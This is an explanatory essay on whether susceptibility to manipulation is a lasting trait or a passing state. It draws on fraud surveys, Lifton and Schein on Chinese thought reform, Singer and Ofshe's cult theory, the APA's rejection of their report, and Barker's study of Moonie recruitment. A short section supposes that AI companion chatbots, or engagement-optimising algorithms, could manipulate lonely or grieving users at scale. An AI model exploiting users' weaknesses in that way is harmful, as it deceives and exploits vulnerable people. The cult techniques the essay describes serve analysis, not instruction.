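# Is susceptibility to manipulation a trait of a few people or a condition anyone can be in?

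## What trait, state and situation mean here

Susceptibility to manipulation is the chance that a person exposed to a particular attempt at influence gives in to it. Some people see it as an unusual weakness that a small group carries through life. Others think almost anyone can acquire it for a while through grief, isolation, exhaustion or close management by others. This disagreement appears throughout research on cults and fraud, and now extends to chatbots that people use for company.

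Suppose two students meet the same recruiter outside a library. He invites both to a free dinner without mentioning that a religious group is paying for it. Anna says she is busy. Beth goes, enjoys herself, signs up for a weekend retreat and has moved in with the group by the end of term. Perhaps Beth has always been easily led, or perhaps she was grieving because her father had died in the spring. The retreat itself may have persuaded her, in which case Anna might have joined too if she had gone. Or the recruiter may have tried Anna once and Beth on six afternoons. Someone who knows only that Beth joined and Anna did not can't tell which explanation is right, and the explanations lead to different predictions. If Beth has always been easily led, the next recruiter will probably succeed with her too. If she was grieving, she may be as hard to recruit as anybody else two years later.

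### Manipulation, persuasion and coercion

Manipulation is influence that works by deceiving people or exploiting a weakness in how they decide, without giving them reasons they could weigh. *Power and dignity* (Zardiashvili, 2024), a doctoral thesis on online advertising, distinguishes it from persuasion and coercion with the example of a teacher who wants healthy students to attend in person during the Covid-19 pandemic, although they may also join online. Arguing that discussion flows better in the room is persuasion. Offering chocolate cake after class is also persuasion, because staying at home remains an acceptable choice. If the university changes its policy and the teacher marks online students absent, the students are coerced, because they know they no longer have an acceptable alternative. If the teacher only pretends that the policy has changed, the students are manipulated, because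 they deliberate about options that the teacher has misdescribed.

Philosophers have not agreed on a definition of manipulation. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Ethics of Manipulation* (2018) reviews the main candidates and finds problems with each. Some writers define manipulation as influence that bypasses reason, but hardly anything short of hypnosis or subliminal advertising, as popularly imagined, bypasses reason completely. Others, including Zardiashvili, define it as hidden influence, but the target of a guilt trip or constant nagging usually sees what is going on. A definition based on trickery can cover guilt trips, which trick people into feeling more guilt than they should, but it has trouble with nagging and peer pressure, where the manipulator need not fool anybody. Defining manipulation as pressure that falls short of coercion covers nagging but leaves out lies.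 In 1978 the philosopher Joel Rudinow defined manipulation as either deception or playing on a supposed weakness of the target. The definition at the head of this discussion is close to his, and neither explains what the two halves have in common. Felicia Ackerman and Shlomo Cohen think the search for a strict definition is hopeless.

Who looks susceptible depends partly on how manipulation is defined. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy suggests that if manipulation is trickery, less intellectually sophisticated people should be especially open to it, but if it is pressure, then financial, social or emotional desperation should matter more. The trickery definition points towards something fairly lasting in a person, while the pressure definition points towards circumstances that may change. These are inferences from the definitions, not measurements, but they are a reason to keep both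 alternatives in Rudinow's definition and rely on evidence to determine who is susceptible.

### Traits, states and settings

A trait is a difference between people that persists across many situations and years. A state is a temporary condition of a person, such as grief, loneliness or lack of sleep. The situation is the person's external circumstances at the time, such as who else is in the room, how long there is to decide, and whether leaving is easy.

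The word "loneliness" can describe either a trait or a state. *A Moment Versus a Lifetime* distinguishes short-lived loneliness, which often follows a break-up or a bereavement, from chronic loneliness, which can last a lifetime. Researchers at first called loneliness chronic only if it had lasted two years, and they still have no agreed cut-off. *Construction and Validation of a Scale to Measure Loneliness and Isolation* cites estimates that 15–30% of people live with long-term loneliness and 60–80% with occasional loneliness. If occasional loneliness is enough to raise susceptibility to manipulation, most people will be more susceptible at some point, but if only chronic loneliness raises it, the people at risk are a minority. A survey that asks people only once how lonely they feel mixes the two groups.

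Psychologists have argued for decades over how much of behaviour traits and situations each explain. In the 1960s they could not find substantial correlations between traits and what people did at a given moment, and Walter Mischel rejected the idea of stable traits for lack of evidence. *How Similar Are Students' Aggregated State Emotions to Their Self-Reported Trait Emotions?* recounts Seymour Epstein's reply that broad, stable dispositions can exist even though situations strongly affect behaviour. Many psychologists now think of a trait as a pattern in a person's states over time. An extravert is quiet at some parties but is outgoing more often than an introvert. The correlation between the trait and behaviour at any single moment is still modest. *How Individual Differences in Empathy Predict Moments of Empathy in Everyday Life* gives .21 for extraversion, so the trait accounts for about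 4% of the variation in how outgoing people are at a particular time. If susceptibility to manipulation works the same way, which it could, a real trait might help a good deal in predicting how often Beth will be manipulated over the next twenty years, but very little in predicting whether she will be on one afternoon outside the library.

Separating the two takes repeated measurement. In the approach that *Making Multimethod Latent State–Trait Models for Random and Fixed Situations Accessible* explains, psychologists test the same people on several occasions and split each score into parts:

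score = trait + state + error

The trait part stays the same for one person across occasions. The state part is that person's departure from it on a given occasion, and it includes both the effect of the setting and the person's own way of reacting to that setting. Separating the two requires measuring the same person more than once. Psychologists can do this for suggestibility, the tendency to accept what another person implies or asserts, by repeating a standard test. This doesn't work for joining a religious group, because most recruits join once, and a researcher who meets them afterwards has a single observation that combines all the parts.

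The parts can also depend on one another. The diathesis–stress model, an old idea in the study of mental illness described in *Vantage sensitivity*, holds that a lasting predisposition causes trouble when outside stress arrives. Applied to Beth, it would mean that her father's death made her susceptible to the recruiter only because she was already predisposed, and that a bereaved student without that predisposition would have walked past. Lee, Lay and colleagues (2020) found a similar dependence in *Loneliness and Social Engagement*, when they followed 95 older adults for ten days. On days when they felt lonelier than usual, people who were seldom lonely did more for others, while people who were generally lonely did less. An average over the whole group might have suggested that a lonely day makes no difference. The study is small, however, and has nothing to do with manipulation.

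A setting can also produce the state it exploits. A retreat that keeps its guests up late and away from their phones makes rested, well-connected people tired and isolated by Sunday. Thought reform, Robert Lifton's name for the Chinese communist programme of confession and re-education, is a far harsher case. One person can also do something similar to another without an institution. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that gaslighting, which means making people doubt their own judgement, may leave them more open to further manipulation. In such cases, an interview with the target a week earlier would have revealed no weakness.

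### Why exposure needs separate treatment

Exposure is whether and how often a person meets an attempt at manipulation. It is easy to confuse with susceptibility because both raise the number of people who are deceived. Suppose fraudsters call each of a thousand lonely people twenty times a year and each of a thousand other people five times, and both groups give way to one call in fifty. The lonely group will give way about 400 times and the other group about 100 times. A researcher who interviewed only the victims would meet about four lonely people for every one who was not, and might well conclude that loneliness weakens resistance, even though both groups in this example are equally resistant.

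*A Moment's Notice* (Williams, Choi-Allum and colleagues, 2022) surveyed Americans about scams for AARP, an organisation for older people. Those who had lost money reported an average of 4.0 stressful life events, against 1.9 among those who had not. The victims had also encountered 58% more fraud attempts, so stress may not explain all of the difference in losses. The averages do not show how much the extra attempts contributed. Fraudsters also choose whom to pursue. *The Effects of Risky Behaviors and Social Factors* (DeLiema, Gao and colleagues, 2024) cites an experiment in which researchers answered online scammers with automated messages from invented people, and the scammers preferred to deal with an older widow.

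One remedy is to study only people who have already been targeted. In *Exposed to Scams*, DeLiema, Fletcher and colleagues (2019) surveyed 1,408 Americans and Canadians who had been targeted by a scam and reported it to the Better Business Bureau, a consumer organisation. Of these, 47% had not engaged with the fraudster, 30% had engaged without losing money, and 23% had lost money. Those who had lost money were lonelier, averaging 4.5 against 4.0 on a scale from 3 to 9. The gap is modest, and the researchers measured loneliness after the scam, so the fraud itself could have made people lonelier.

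The channel made a much larger difference. Of the people the fraudster telephoned, 11% lost money, compared with 53% of those who encountered the scam on social media. Even this comparison does not hold exposure entirely constant, because anyone can get a scam call, while someone who finds a fraudulent shop on a website was often already looking to buy something.

For a later survey, DeLiema and colleagues wrote to addresses from which, according to US postal inspectors, someone had recently answered a fraudulent mailing. They received 934 completed questionnaires. Among the older victims, those with habits that increase their exposure to fraud, such as entering sweepstakes and answering calls from unknown numbers, tended to lose money more often. So did those who were lonely. Exposure through these habits therefore probably doesn't fully explain why lonely people lose money more often, though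 the survey could not count every approach by a fraudster.

### Three sources of vulnerability

Philosophers use "vulnerability" to mean openness to harm of any kind, including manipulation. *Why Bioethics Needs a Concept of Vulnerability* (Rogers, Mackenzie and Dodds, 2012) divides vulnerability by its source. Inherent vulnerability comes from having a body and needing other people. Everyone is vulnerable to hunger, for example, even if few people in rich countries are in danger of starving. Situational vulnerability comes from a person's circumstances, such as living in emergency housing after a flood. A family in that situation may recover in weeks with insurance and government help, but the damage may be permanent without them. Pathogenic vulnerability comes from abusive relationships or unjust institutions, and sometimes from policies that were supposed to help. The paper's example is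 people with cognitive disabilities who are sexually abused by the carers they depend on.

The kinds of vulnerability overlap, and they do not correspond exactly to trait and state. Everyone has inherent vulnerability, though its extent varies with age, health and disability, whereas a trait describes how people differ. Situational vulnerability to manipulation has a narrower meaning here than Rogers and colleagues give the term. It is raised susceptibility that comes from a person's present state or surroundings and can pass. Beth's vulnerability after her bereavement would count. If the group then cut her off from her family so that she had nobody else to turn to, her vulnerability would also become pathogenic.

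Armstrong (2017), in *An Extrinsic Dispositional Account of Vulnerability*, objects that this division uses one word for both the bare possibility of harm and an increased likelihood of it. He prefers to treat all vulnerability as a disposition that depends on surroundings, and he borrows an example from the philosopher Jennifer McKitrick. A defence system outside a city's limits protects it from attack. If the system is switched off, the city becomes vulnerable even though nothing inside it has changed. Similarly, a person whose bodyguards leave becomes vulnerable without having changed.

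Fraud research offers a partial parallel. In the 2019 survey, DeLiema and colleagues found that people with nobody to discuss the offer with were more likely to lose money. The 2024 study found no protection from frequent contact with friends and family. The two results are compatible if people benefit from a second opinion at the right moment, which frequent contact may not provide. Armstrong's account leaves room for traits, since two people in identical surroundings can still respond differently. But on that account, it is odd to call somebody susceptible without saying what they are susceptible to and who they are with.

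### From cults to chatbots

Sociologists use "new religious movement" as a neutral term for most of the groups popularly called cults. One of the best known is the Unification Church, whose members the press nicknamed Moonies. An AI companion is a chatbot built or used for friendship, romance or emotional support, including a general-purpose assistant when people use it that way.

Evidence about recruitment into groups may also apply to companion apps when it concerns the person. If grief makes people readier to accept comfort on bad terms, it could do so whether the comfort comes from a commune or a phone. Evidence about the setting is less likely to apply. A guest at a residential retreat is surrounded by believers who will notice if she leaves the room, while someone using a companion app is usually alone with it and can close it. An explanation of the app's influence therefore has to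 leave out group pressure and confinement, or at least find some substitute for them. The app is also available at any hour, unlike a human recruiter.

A movement is also limited to the people its members have time to approach, and it learns how many of them refuse. A chatbot can talk to millions of people at once, most of whom opened the conversation themselves. The refusal rate among strangers outside a library is a poor guide to how people respond to a companion they have chosen and named. With so many users, even a low rate of harm can affect many people. If one user in a thousand came to harm, that would be ten thousand people on a service with ten million users.

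Operators differ in what they want. A religious movement usually wants members, their work and their belief, while a company may want subscriptions and time spent on its product. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy considers an algorithm that tries out different content and notifications and keeps whatever holds people's attention. It could arrive at techniques that anyone would call manipulative if a person used them, even though no person chose them. Some philosophers say this isn't manipulation, because manipulation requires an intention. Michael Klenk looks instead for carelessness about whether an influence gives people any reasons. Under the definition of manipulation as deception or the exploitation of a weakness, a chatbot can manipulate users whatever its makers intended, because the test is how the influence works on them.

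## The case that ordinary people can be brainwashed

Brainwashing theorists would explain Beth's conversion by what happened to her at the retreat. They hold that some groups use a managed environment to change people who would not otherwise have changed. Anna might well have converted too if she had been at the retreat at a bad moment in her life.

The American journalist Edward Hunter brought the word "brainwashing" into English around 1951, as a translation of a Chinese phrase meaning "wash brain". The psychiatrist Robert Lifton, whose research is the starting point for most later versions of the theory, preferred to call the Chinese programme "thought reform". In *Thought Reform and the Psychology of Totalism* (1961), he complained that people applied "brainwashing" to everything from advertising to natural childbirth, and he rejected the popular picture of an irresistible technique for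 controlling minds.

### Thought reform in Chinese prisons

In 1954 Lifton stopped in Hong Kong on his way home from service as an air force psychiatrist, and stayed for seventeen months. He interviewed 25 Westerners who had just left Chinese prisons and 15 Chinese intellectuals who had gone through thought reform at universities or "revolutionary colleges". About half of the Westerners were missionaries. He usually spent fifteen to twenty hours with each Westerner, beginning soon after their release.

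The Chinese authorities had arrested most of these Westerners in 1951, usually on flimsy or invented evidence of spying, and held them for between one and five years. Because none of them had been looking for a new faith, they are better evidence about ordinary people than converts to a religious movement, who had at least accepted an invitation.

One prisoner, whom Lifton calls Dr Vincent, was a French doctor who had practised in China for twenty years. His interrogators told him that he was a spy and that medicine was his cover. They put him in chains, and his cellmates joined in the accusations. When he protested, they treated the protest as resistance and pressed harder. He also had to denounce friends and colleagues, which made him ashamed and weakened his ties to his old life. At this stage some prisoners thought of suicide, and others heard voices.

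After two months the officials became friendly to Vincent and showed him what an acceptable confession looked like. A priest remembered going before the judges in a sunlit room on Christmas Day. They offered him tea and cigarettes, agreed that his treatment had been too harsh, and asked for a really good confession so that they could close the case. Prisoners now had a reason to help their captors, since they knew the alternative was more harsh treatment.

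Prisoners' early confessions were often wildly invented. Later they learned to redescribe real events as crimes, so that a casual remark about approaching troops became espionage. Instructors also used prisoners' own ideals against them. One asked a priest whether he believed that people should serve others, and then asked who made his bed. The priest had to admit that a servant did. Lifton thought this kind of guilt gave the programme much of its power because the guilt was partly genuine. Towards the end, prisoners lived fairly comfortably among people who praised their progress, and after his release Vincent missed the order of prison life.

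Lifton reports that all 25 of his subjects went through some form of inner surrender, but only one, a Jesuit he calls Father Simon, was still a convert years later. Lifton heard of one or possibly two more among scores of other released prisoners. Three or four years after their release, most of his subjects judged communism more harshly than before their arrest. He called the programme a failure as an attempt to win Westerners over. He also found that fear and guilt from the prison had stayed with his subjects, although many said that the experience had made them more confident and more sensitive to other people.

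Thought reform did better with the Chinese. Lifton's informants thought that a sizeable number of people between 15 and 22, perhaps a majority, became enthusiastic converts, and that conversion grew rarer with age. Most intellectuals accepted part of the message and concentrated on getting by. These impressions are rough, because they come from people who had left China, many of them because they disliked thought reform. In 1957 the Communist Party invited intellectuals to criticise it, and for about a month they attacked the Party, Mao and thought reform itself. Some Party members were among the fiercest critics. Some critics said they had once been enthusiastic and had lost their faith, while others had evidently kept their objections to themselves. Either way, years of thought reform had produced more agreement in public than in private.

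### Prisoners of war in Korea

The Chinese also ran a re-education programme for prisoners taken in the Korean War of 1950–53. Lifton, who had examined some of the returning Americans, considered it a weaker version of what went on inside China. Edgar Schein, a social psychologist then working for the US Army, interviewed prisoners on their way home and later studied Western civilians whom the Chinese had imprisoned. He found that in the camps the Chinese had separated officers and sergeants from their men, leaving the ranks without their usual leaders. They made prisoners attend lectures and group discussions, held back encouraging letters from home, and used informers, which made prisoners afraid to confide in each other. A prisoner who cooperated in some small way might get cigarettes or better food.

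Schein described what he called coercive persuasion in three stages, which he adapted from the psychologist Kurt Lewin:

unfreezing → changing → refreezing

In the first stage, the captors remove whatever supports a prisoner's beliefs. They isolate him, tire him and dispute his account of himself until he is no longer sure of it. In the second, he looks for a way out of his distress and tries out the views of someone around him, perhaps a cellmate who has already confessed and is doing better for it. In the third, the group rewards his new outlook until it becomes habitual. This last stage depends on the group's support, so one would expect a prisoner to drop his new opinions if he goes home to people who find them absurd.

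Several thousand surviving American prisoners went home, and only 21 refused. Schein concluded that the programme had obtained a good deal of collaboration but had largely failed to change beliefs. The camps are therefore fairly good evidence that captors can get many ordinary soldiers to sign things, but not that they can convert anyone they like.

Lawrence Hinkle and Harold Wolff, two doctors who studied communist interrogation for the US government, raised a further objection in 1956. They found no new science in the methods, which looked like old police practice. They also thought that the few prisoners who really converted had mostly been sympathetic to communism, or at odds with their own society, before their arrest. If that is right, the converts differed from other prisoners to begin with, and the treatment brought out a leaning they already had.

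Lifton's Chinese cases suggest that sympathy for communism was not enough by itself for thought reform to succeed. Two of the people who resisted most strongly, Mr Hu and Grace Wu, had a higher opinion of communism before their thought reform than after it. But this doesn't show that the programme could convert people with no sympathy for communism, and Lifton's Western cases suggest that it seldom did.

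The brainwashing theorists explain the low number of lasting converts differently. In *Attacks on Peripheral versus Central Elements of Self*, Ofshe and Singer (1986) argue that such programmes do not permanently change anyone's attitudes, but suppress the person's old outlook until they leave those surroundings. Someone who had only pretended to agree would also go back to normal on leaving, which makes the two hard to tell apart. But Ofshe and Singer point out that many released prisoners kept expressing their captors' opinions for a short time after they were free, when they no longer had any reason to pretend. Vincent, for instance, still distrusted the non-communist world when he arrived in Hong Kong. Pretence is a poor explanation for this, though the effect lasted only weeks or months.

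### Lifton's eight criteria

Lifton used the interviews to identify eight features of what he called a totalist environment, one that tries to take over a person's whole life and thought. He intended them as a test for any group, whatever its beliefs.

- Milieu control. The group controls what members read, hear and say to one another.
- Mystical manipulation. Leaders arrange experiences so that they seem to happen spontaneously, and justify this by a higher purpose.
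- The demand for purity. Members divide the world into pure and impure. Nobody can meet the standard, so everybody feels guilty.
- The cult of confession. Members must keep revealing themselves, and the group treats their private thoughts as its property.
- Sacred science. Members may not question the doctrine, which the leaders present as both holy and scientifically exact.
- Loading the language. Stock phrases put an end to argument. In China, calling an idea "bourgeois" was enough to dismiss it.
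- Doctrine over person. If a member's experience conflicts with the doctrine, the member must have misunderstood the experience.
- Dispensing of existence. The group decides whose lives count, and outsiders' lives count for less.

Lifton wrote that people differ a great deal in how easily they feel guilt and shame, and he traced the differences to early life. But he regarded these as differences of degree, because everyone feels some guilt and shame. He therefore treated susceptibility to these pressures as a trait that varies from person to person, but denied that anyone is immune.

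By the 1970s, former members of new religious movements and their parents were coming to Lifton for advice. In the preface to the 1989 edition of his book, he wrote that cults used patterns of thought reform similar to those he had seen in China. He had also heard that cult leaders were studying his chapter on the eight criteria, ostensibly to help their own groups avoid meeting those criteria.

### Groups that use no force

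Margaret Singer, a clinical psychologist who had worked with Schein on the returned prisoners, and the sociologist Richard Ofshe had to explain how a religious movement in California could produce similar effects when it could not lock people up for three years. They argued that physical force had never been the main cause. Students at revolutionary universities and training schools had usually enrolled voluntarily, and nobody beat them. Yet Hinkle and Wolff reported that most students at the training schools eventually reached a crisis of tears and depression, often followed by a feeling of conversion. Ofshe and Singer found no reports of frequent psychotic breakdowns among imprisoned Westerners or American soldiers. They inferred that pressure from companions who know a person's secrets is harder to withstand than pressure from guards.

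The inference is weaker than they suggest. As they acknowledge, nobody had published breakdown rates for either group. Lifton also describes prisoners with delusions and hallucinations, including a priest who believed that his consul was visiting the prison. And many Chinese participants who weren't physically abused knew they might go to prison if they resisted, so they were still under threat of force.

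Ofshe and Singer's account of the newer groups rests only partly on that comparison. They argue that a group without police powers begins with something the recruit already wants, such as an exercise class, a cure or a spiritual movement. Members are warm and attentive, and they gradually ask for more. The recruit may move into a shared house, take a job in the group's business and hand over her savings. Old friends see less of her and find her harder to understand, while any relatives who join come under the same authority. If the group then expelled her, she would lose her home, her work and the people she cares about all at once.

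Rules against voicing doubts also play a large part in changing a member's beliefs. A member who never hears anyone disagree will assume that she is the only doubter. Saying one thing every day while thinking another is tiring, and she can end the strain by deciding that the group is right, or that she will trust it even where she doesn't understand. Ofshe and Singer think this works only while members hide their doubts from each other. If she learned that her critics secretly shared her doubts, their criticism would have much less effect on her.

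Ofshe and Singer also think that while Chinese instructors mostly attacked political opinions and class background, some newer groups attack family relationships, sexual history, painful memories and people's trust in their own perceptions. These groups may use hypnosis to have a recruit relive a rape or a parent's death, then offer their doctrine as relief from the distress. Ofshe and Singer expect this to produce faster conversions and more psychological injuries. Their evidence includes seven people who became seriously disturbed during or shortly after a mass training course, only one of whom had a history of disorder. One can't say how dangerous the course was without knowing how many people took it and came to no harm.

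Their wider analysis is based on interviews with well over a thousand current or former participants and their relatives. They do not name most of the organisations, citing confidentiality and court orders, so other researchers would have trouble checking their findings.

Singer later reduced the theory to six conditions.

| Condition | What the group does | What this is meant to do to the recruit |
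|---|---|---|
| Keep the person unaware | Moves in small steps and hides the final aim | She never reaches an obvious point at which to object |
| Control time and surroundings | Fills her day, or gives her chants to repeat in her lunch hour if she works elsewhere | She has little time for other people or for second thoughts |
| Create powerlessness and dependence | Separates her from friends, work and money, and keeps her busy and tired | She loses confidence in her own judgement and leans on the group's |
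| Suppress old behaviour | Meets her former interests and opinions with disapproval | She stops showing them |
| Teach new behaviour | Gives her a confusing doctrine to learn and rewards signs of agreement | She acts as if she understands, and comes to think that she does |
| Allow no criticism | Treats each complaint as a fault in the person who makes it | She doubts herself when something seems wrong |

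Some of Singer's examples are mundane. One group put newcomers into a game of dodgeball with complicated, changing rules that only older members knew. Afterwards it gave them an easy task, standing up and confessing a past misdeed, and people who had just failed at the game were glad to succeed at something. In another example, a young man arrived at a lecture, saw a row of shoes along the wall and took his off. He lowered his voice because everybody else was speaking softly, and he kept his questions to himself. Singer uses the case to illustrate how people adapt without noticing. But although the man had gone along with each of these small steps, he declined when the group asked him to come again.

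Singer accepts that many people refuse, but she argues that a technique can be effective without working on everyone. She adds that its effects are not permanent. Most people who attend a movement's recruitment workshops go home without joining, so the theory has to be about what the setting does to some of those who stay.

### Who the theorists think is at risk

In 1983 the American Psychological Association set up a committee on coercive psychological techniques, which led to a task force chaired by Singer. Singer, Goldstein and colleagues (1986) wrote in *Report of the Task Force on Deceptive and Indirect Techniques of Persuasion* that no single personality profile describes the people who join cults, and that many recruits were well-adjusted high achievers from intact families.

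This strong claim about situations still allows susceptibility to vary between people and over time. The task force listed factors that might predispose a person to join. Some are temporary, such as a broken romance or trouble at school. Others, such as dependency and an excessively trusting nature, seem more like traits. The list also includes ignorance of how groups manipulate people, which basic information might correct. So the theorists' typical recruit is a normal person who meets the group at a vulnerable time and is then placed in an environment the group manages. Beth fits this description well. Her bereavement would explain why she accepted the invitation, and the retreat would explain why she was living with the group by the end of term.

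The weakness of this case is where its evidence came from. Clinicians mostly met people who had joined and been harmed, or their worried families, and seldom met those who had attended a meeting and gone home. The cases also came disproportionately from one movement. Flo Conway and colleagues surveyed 426 former members, of whom 44% had belonged to the Unification Church and 70% had left after "deprogramming", in which someone, usually acting for the family, tried to argue them out of their beliefs. Michael Langone, who served on the task force, later surveyed 301 former members of 101 groups. Only 5% came from the Unification Church and 13% had been deprogrammed. Langone came to think that critics of cults had generalised too much from the Unification Church, particularly its camp at Boonville in California, where recruitment was unusually systematic.

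### Galanti's weekend

The anthropologist Geri-Ann Galanti saw some of this recruitment in the early 1980s, during a weekend at Camp K, another Unification Church camp in northern California. She pretended to be a schoolteacher who had come across the church by chance. She looked in particular for lack of sleep and poor food, and found neither. She got up at half past eight or nine, when she was tired of lying in bed, and people kept feeding her. The church had a reputation for concealing its identity from newcomers, but members told her at the door who they were. She found the lectures dull, spent them picking holes in the argument, and never felt her beliefs shift.

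The members still influenced Galanti. When one told her how open she was, she recognised this as "love bombing", the church's practice of showering newcomers with affection, but she enjoyed it anyway. At least a dozen people told her how great her dance in the talent show was, though it was silly and she had had five minutes to make it up. She had liked the volleyball best on Saturday, but when the group discussed their favourite parts, the others were naming lectures and religious films, so she said she had enjoyed meeting nice people. By the end she was fond of two of the women and felt guilty about deceiving them. When a former Moonie collected her, she asked him to remind her what was so bad about the Moonies.

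Galanti concluded that "brainwashing" is an intense form of the socialisation every child goes through. It changes a newcomer's feelings first, and their beliefs follow if they stay long enough. She worried that warnings about brainwashing leave people unprepared for how friendly it is, because the warnings lead them to expect something sinister.

Her account is useful because she knew the techniques and they affected her anyway, which suggests that knowledge gives limited protection. But it is one person's report of two and a half days, and she went home on schedule without accepting any of the doctrine, so she could not observe the later step from liking the members to believing them. She also wasn't sure how sincere their affection was, which affects whether it counts as manipulation. Faking praise to recruit someone is deceptive, but real warmth from people who also hope that person will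 join is harder to classify.

### What the psychologists' board rejected

The task force sent its report to the American Psychological Association's board for social and ethical responsibility in 1986. Thomas (1986), in *APA Memorandum on Brainwashing 1986*, told the task force that board members generally thought the report was good, though some had mixed feelings about its narrow scope. The board asked for outside reviews before deciding because the subject was so important.

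Both outside reviewers harshly criticized the task force's report. Benjamin Beit-Hallahmi of the University of Haifa wrote that psychologists knew too little about techniques of persuasion to support it, and that "brainwashing" was a sensational word that explained nothing. Jeffrey Fisher of the University of Connecticut said that there were no good, hard data in the area and that the conclusions went beyond the evidence. He also objected to the task force's definition of a "totalist" cult, which was based partly on the use of unethical manipulation and on actual or possible harm. He pointed out that researchers would have to establish case by case whether a particular group met that definition.

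In the American Psychological Association's *Memorandum* (1987), dated 11 May, the board wrote that it was "unable to accept" the report, which it said lacked "the scientific rigor and evenhanded critical approach necessary for APA imprimatur". Two board members had also reviewed the report, and the board said all four reviewers had independently agreed that it had significant deficiencies. The board asked the task force's members not to circulate the report without saying that the board had found it unacceptable. It also warned them against using their appointment to imply that the association supported their views.

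The board wrote that it lacked sufficient information to take a position on brainwashing. It did not write that brainwashing never happens or that the groups in question were harmless. It enclosed Beit-Hallahmi's remarks about the word without adopting them.

People on both sides have read more into the decision than that. Critics of the theory often cite it as a refutation. In 1992 Singer and Ofshe sued the association and a number of scholars, alleging a conspiracy to destroy their reputations as expert witnesses. Their own lawyer described the decision as a rejection of the theory's scientific validity. A court dismissed the case in 1994, treating the dispute as part of a public debate among academics. The board's criticism of the evidence was fair, and the task force had already conceded part of it. Singer and colleagues wrote that no reliable data existed for comparing how often people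 were harmed in religious cults and in the rest of society. They suggested studying ten to fifteen randomly chosen groups in depth.

### Why members stay

In the late 1990s the sociologist Benjamin Zablocki defended a narrower version of the theory. He thought people usually join a group for ordinary reasons, such as friendship or interest in the teaching, and that brainwashing begins after they have joined. If the group succeeds, it turns a member into what he called a deployable agent, someone who carries out the leader's wishes even when nobody is watching.

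Zablocki looked for the effect of brainwashing in exit costs, meaning what a member would lose by leaving. Outsiders can easily see some of these losses, such as a home, savings or friends, but others exist only for the member. Suppose Beth has spent two years rebuilding her idea of herself around the group's leader. She may have money in the bank and a sister who would take her in, and still feel that she would have no identity outside the group. An observer who sees only that nothing physically stops her from leaving will conclude that she stays because she likes it there.

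Zablocki's version avoids several of the objections because it doesn't require high rates of joining or recruits who were unsympathetic beforehand. It does require evidence that some members stay when they would otherwise want to go, which is hard to get. In Langone's survey, 60% had left their groups without outside intervention, so leaving was clearly possible for many. But the survey included only people who had left, so it would have missed members whose exit costs were too high.

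Sociologists have not settled the matter. Kent and Lindquist, in *Contextualizing Debates About Brainwashing Within the Discipline of Sociology*, review Zablocki's dispute with the psychologist Dick Anthony and find that scholars have used "brainwashing" for both an organised programme and the psychological condition it supposedly produces. Former members' accounts and a group's own papers may establish that it isolated people and made them confess, but showing that this made any of them unable to leave requires evidence about the members themselves. Money and politics have made the argument harder to resolve. Scholars on both sides have testified in court, and some of the movements have sponsored academic work.

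## The case that recruits choose and most people refuse

The clinicians who developed the brainwashing theory mostly met people who had joined a movement. Eileen Barker, a sociologist at the London School of Economics, also counted the people who attended a recruitment workshop but didn't join. *The Making of a Moonie* (1984), her study of the Unification Church in Britain, became the critics' main evidence that recruits choose and most people refuse.

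In *Stepping out of the ivory tower*, Barker (2011) describes how she gained access to the Unification Church. In the early 1970s, while researching scientists' views on religion, she was invited to a conference and then found that the invitation came from the church. Some time later a member called Matthew, who had a history degree from Cambridge, complained to her that a sociologist was about to give a paper on the church based only on the press and one disaffected former member. Barker replied that the church didn't let scholars in, so the sociologist had little alternative. Matthew asked whether she would like to do a study herself.

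It took her about two years to get the terms she wanted. She insisted on funding from outside the church, which the Social Science Research Council provided, and on a complete list of British members so that she could choose interviewees at random. The church feared that the list might reach journalists or deprogrammers, so she and the church compromised on one that gave every member's dates of birth and joining but only part of each name.

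Barker's interviews usually lasted eight hours or more. She also lived in church centres for days or weeks at a time, and gave questionnaires to members and to comparison groups. Field's *Demographic profile of members and prospective joiners of the Unification Church* lists samples of 224 British members, 217 people who had attended workshops and 1,621 who had applied to attend one. Opponents of the church accused Barker of being a Moonie, or of letting the Moonies use her. Random selection prevented the leaders from sending her their happiest members. Members could still describe their conversions in the church's terms, but her most important result came from counting who joined and didn't depend on what they told her.

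### The London workshops

Barker followed everyone who attended a residential workshop in the London area during 1979, a total of 1,017 people according to Anthony and Robbins (2004) in *Conversion and "Brainwashing" in New Religious Movements*. The church controlled nearly everything about these weekends. Barker explains in *In God's Name* that guests had no contact with the outside world and few chances to talk to one another without a member listening. A member often went with them even to the bathroom.

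She needed a definition of choice that she could check against evidence, so she counted a person as choosing to join if they could see at least two options in advance and used their past experience and the values they already held to decide between them. She reasoned that if the workshop alone produced converts, everyone who attended should become a Moonie, whatever they were like beforehand.

About 90% did not join. Most of those who did left within two years, without help from deprogrammers. Barker concluded that people could resist the church's techniques and that the effects were reversible. She later found that a large majority of the first members' children had also left, although the church could influence them from birth.

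Anthony and Robbins, both critics of the brainwashing theory, give the figures for each stage. The figures up to joining combine Barker's results with those of a similar American study by the psychiatrist Marc Galanter. The last two rows are Barker's alone. The right-hand column comes from dividing these figures.

| Stage | Share of the original guests | Share of those who reached the previous stage |
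|---|---|---|
| Two-day workshop | 100% | – |
| Seven-day workshop | 29–30% | 29–30% |
| 21-day workshop | 17–18% | about 60% |
| Joined full-time | 8–9% | about half |
| Still full-time after one year | 5% | about 60% |
| Still full-time after two years | 4% | about 80% |

Most of the refusals came at the end of the first weekend. About half of those who went on to the 21-day workshop joined, which gives critics of the brainwashing theory much less support. A brainwashing theorist could say that the longer people stay in a managed environment, the harder they find it to refuse. Barker could answer that the people who came back for three more weeks already liked what they had heard. The figures fit both explanations, because the guests decided at each stage whether to continue.

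Barker also estimated that only about one in 100 of the people whom members approached in the street agreed to attend the workshop. At that rate, the church had to approach roughly a thousand people to gain one full-time member.

### Who joined

Barker compared the people who joined with guests who completed the workshops but did not join, with members who soon left, and with people of similar background who had no connection with the church. As Anthony and Robbins summarise her results, the joiners tended to come from conventional, respectable homes and had gone to church more in childhood than any of the comparison groups. They were fairly well educated, leaned more to the political right than the outsiders did, and were more likely to say they had been actively trying to improve the world. The members who soon left had been even more idealistic.

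Sexton (1984), in *Tuna-fishing Messiah*, a review of Barker's book, notes further differences. The joiners had often gone through a "dip" in happiness and self-confidence later than most people do, like a delayed adolescence. Barker asked people what their ideals in life had been when they met the church. The answer that best separated the Moonies from everyone else was that they had wanted "something" but did not know what. Otherwise, British members resembled the British comparison group more than they resembled American or European members.

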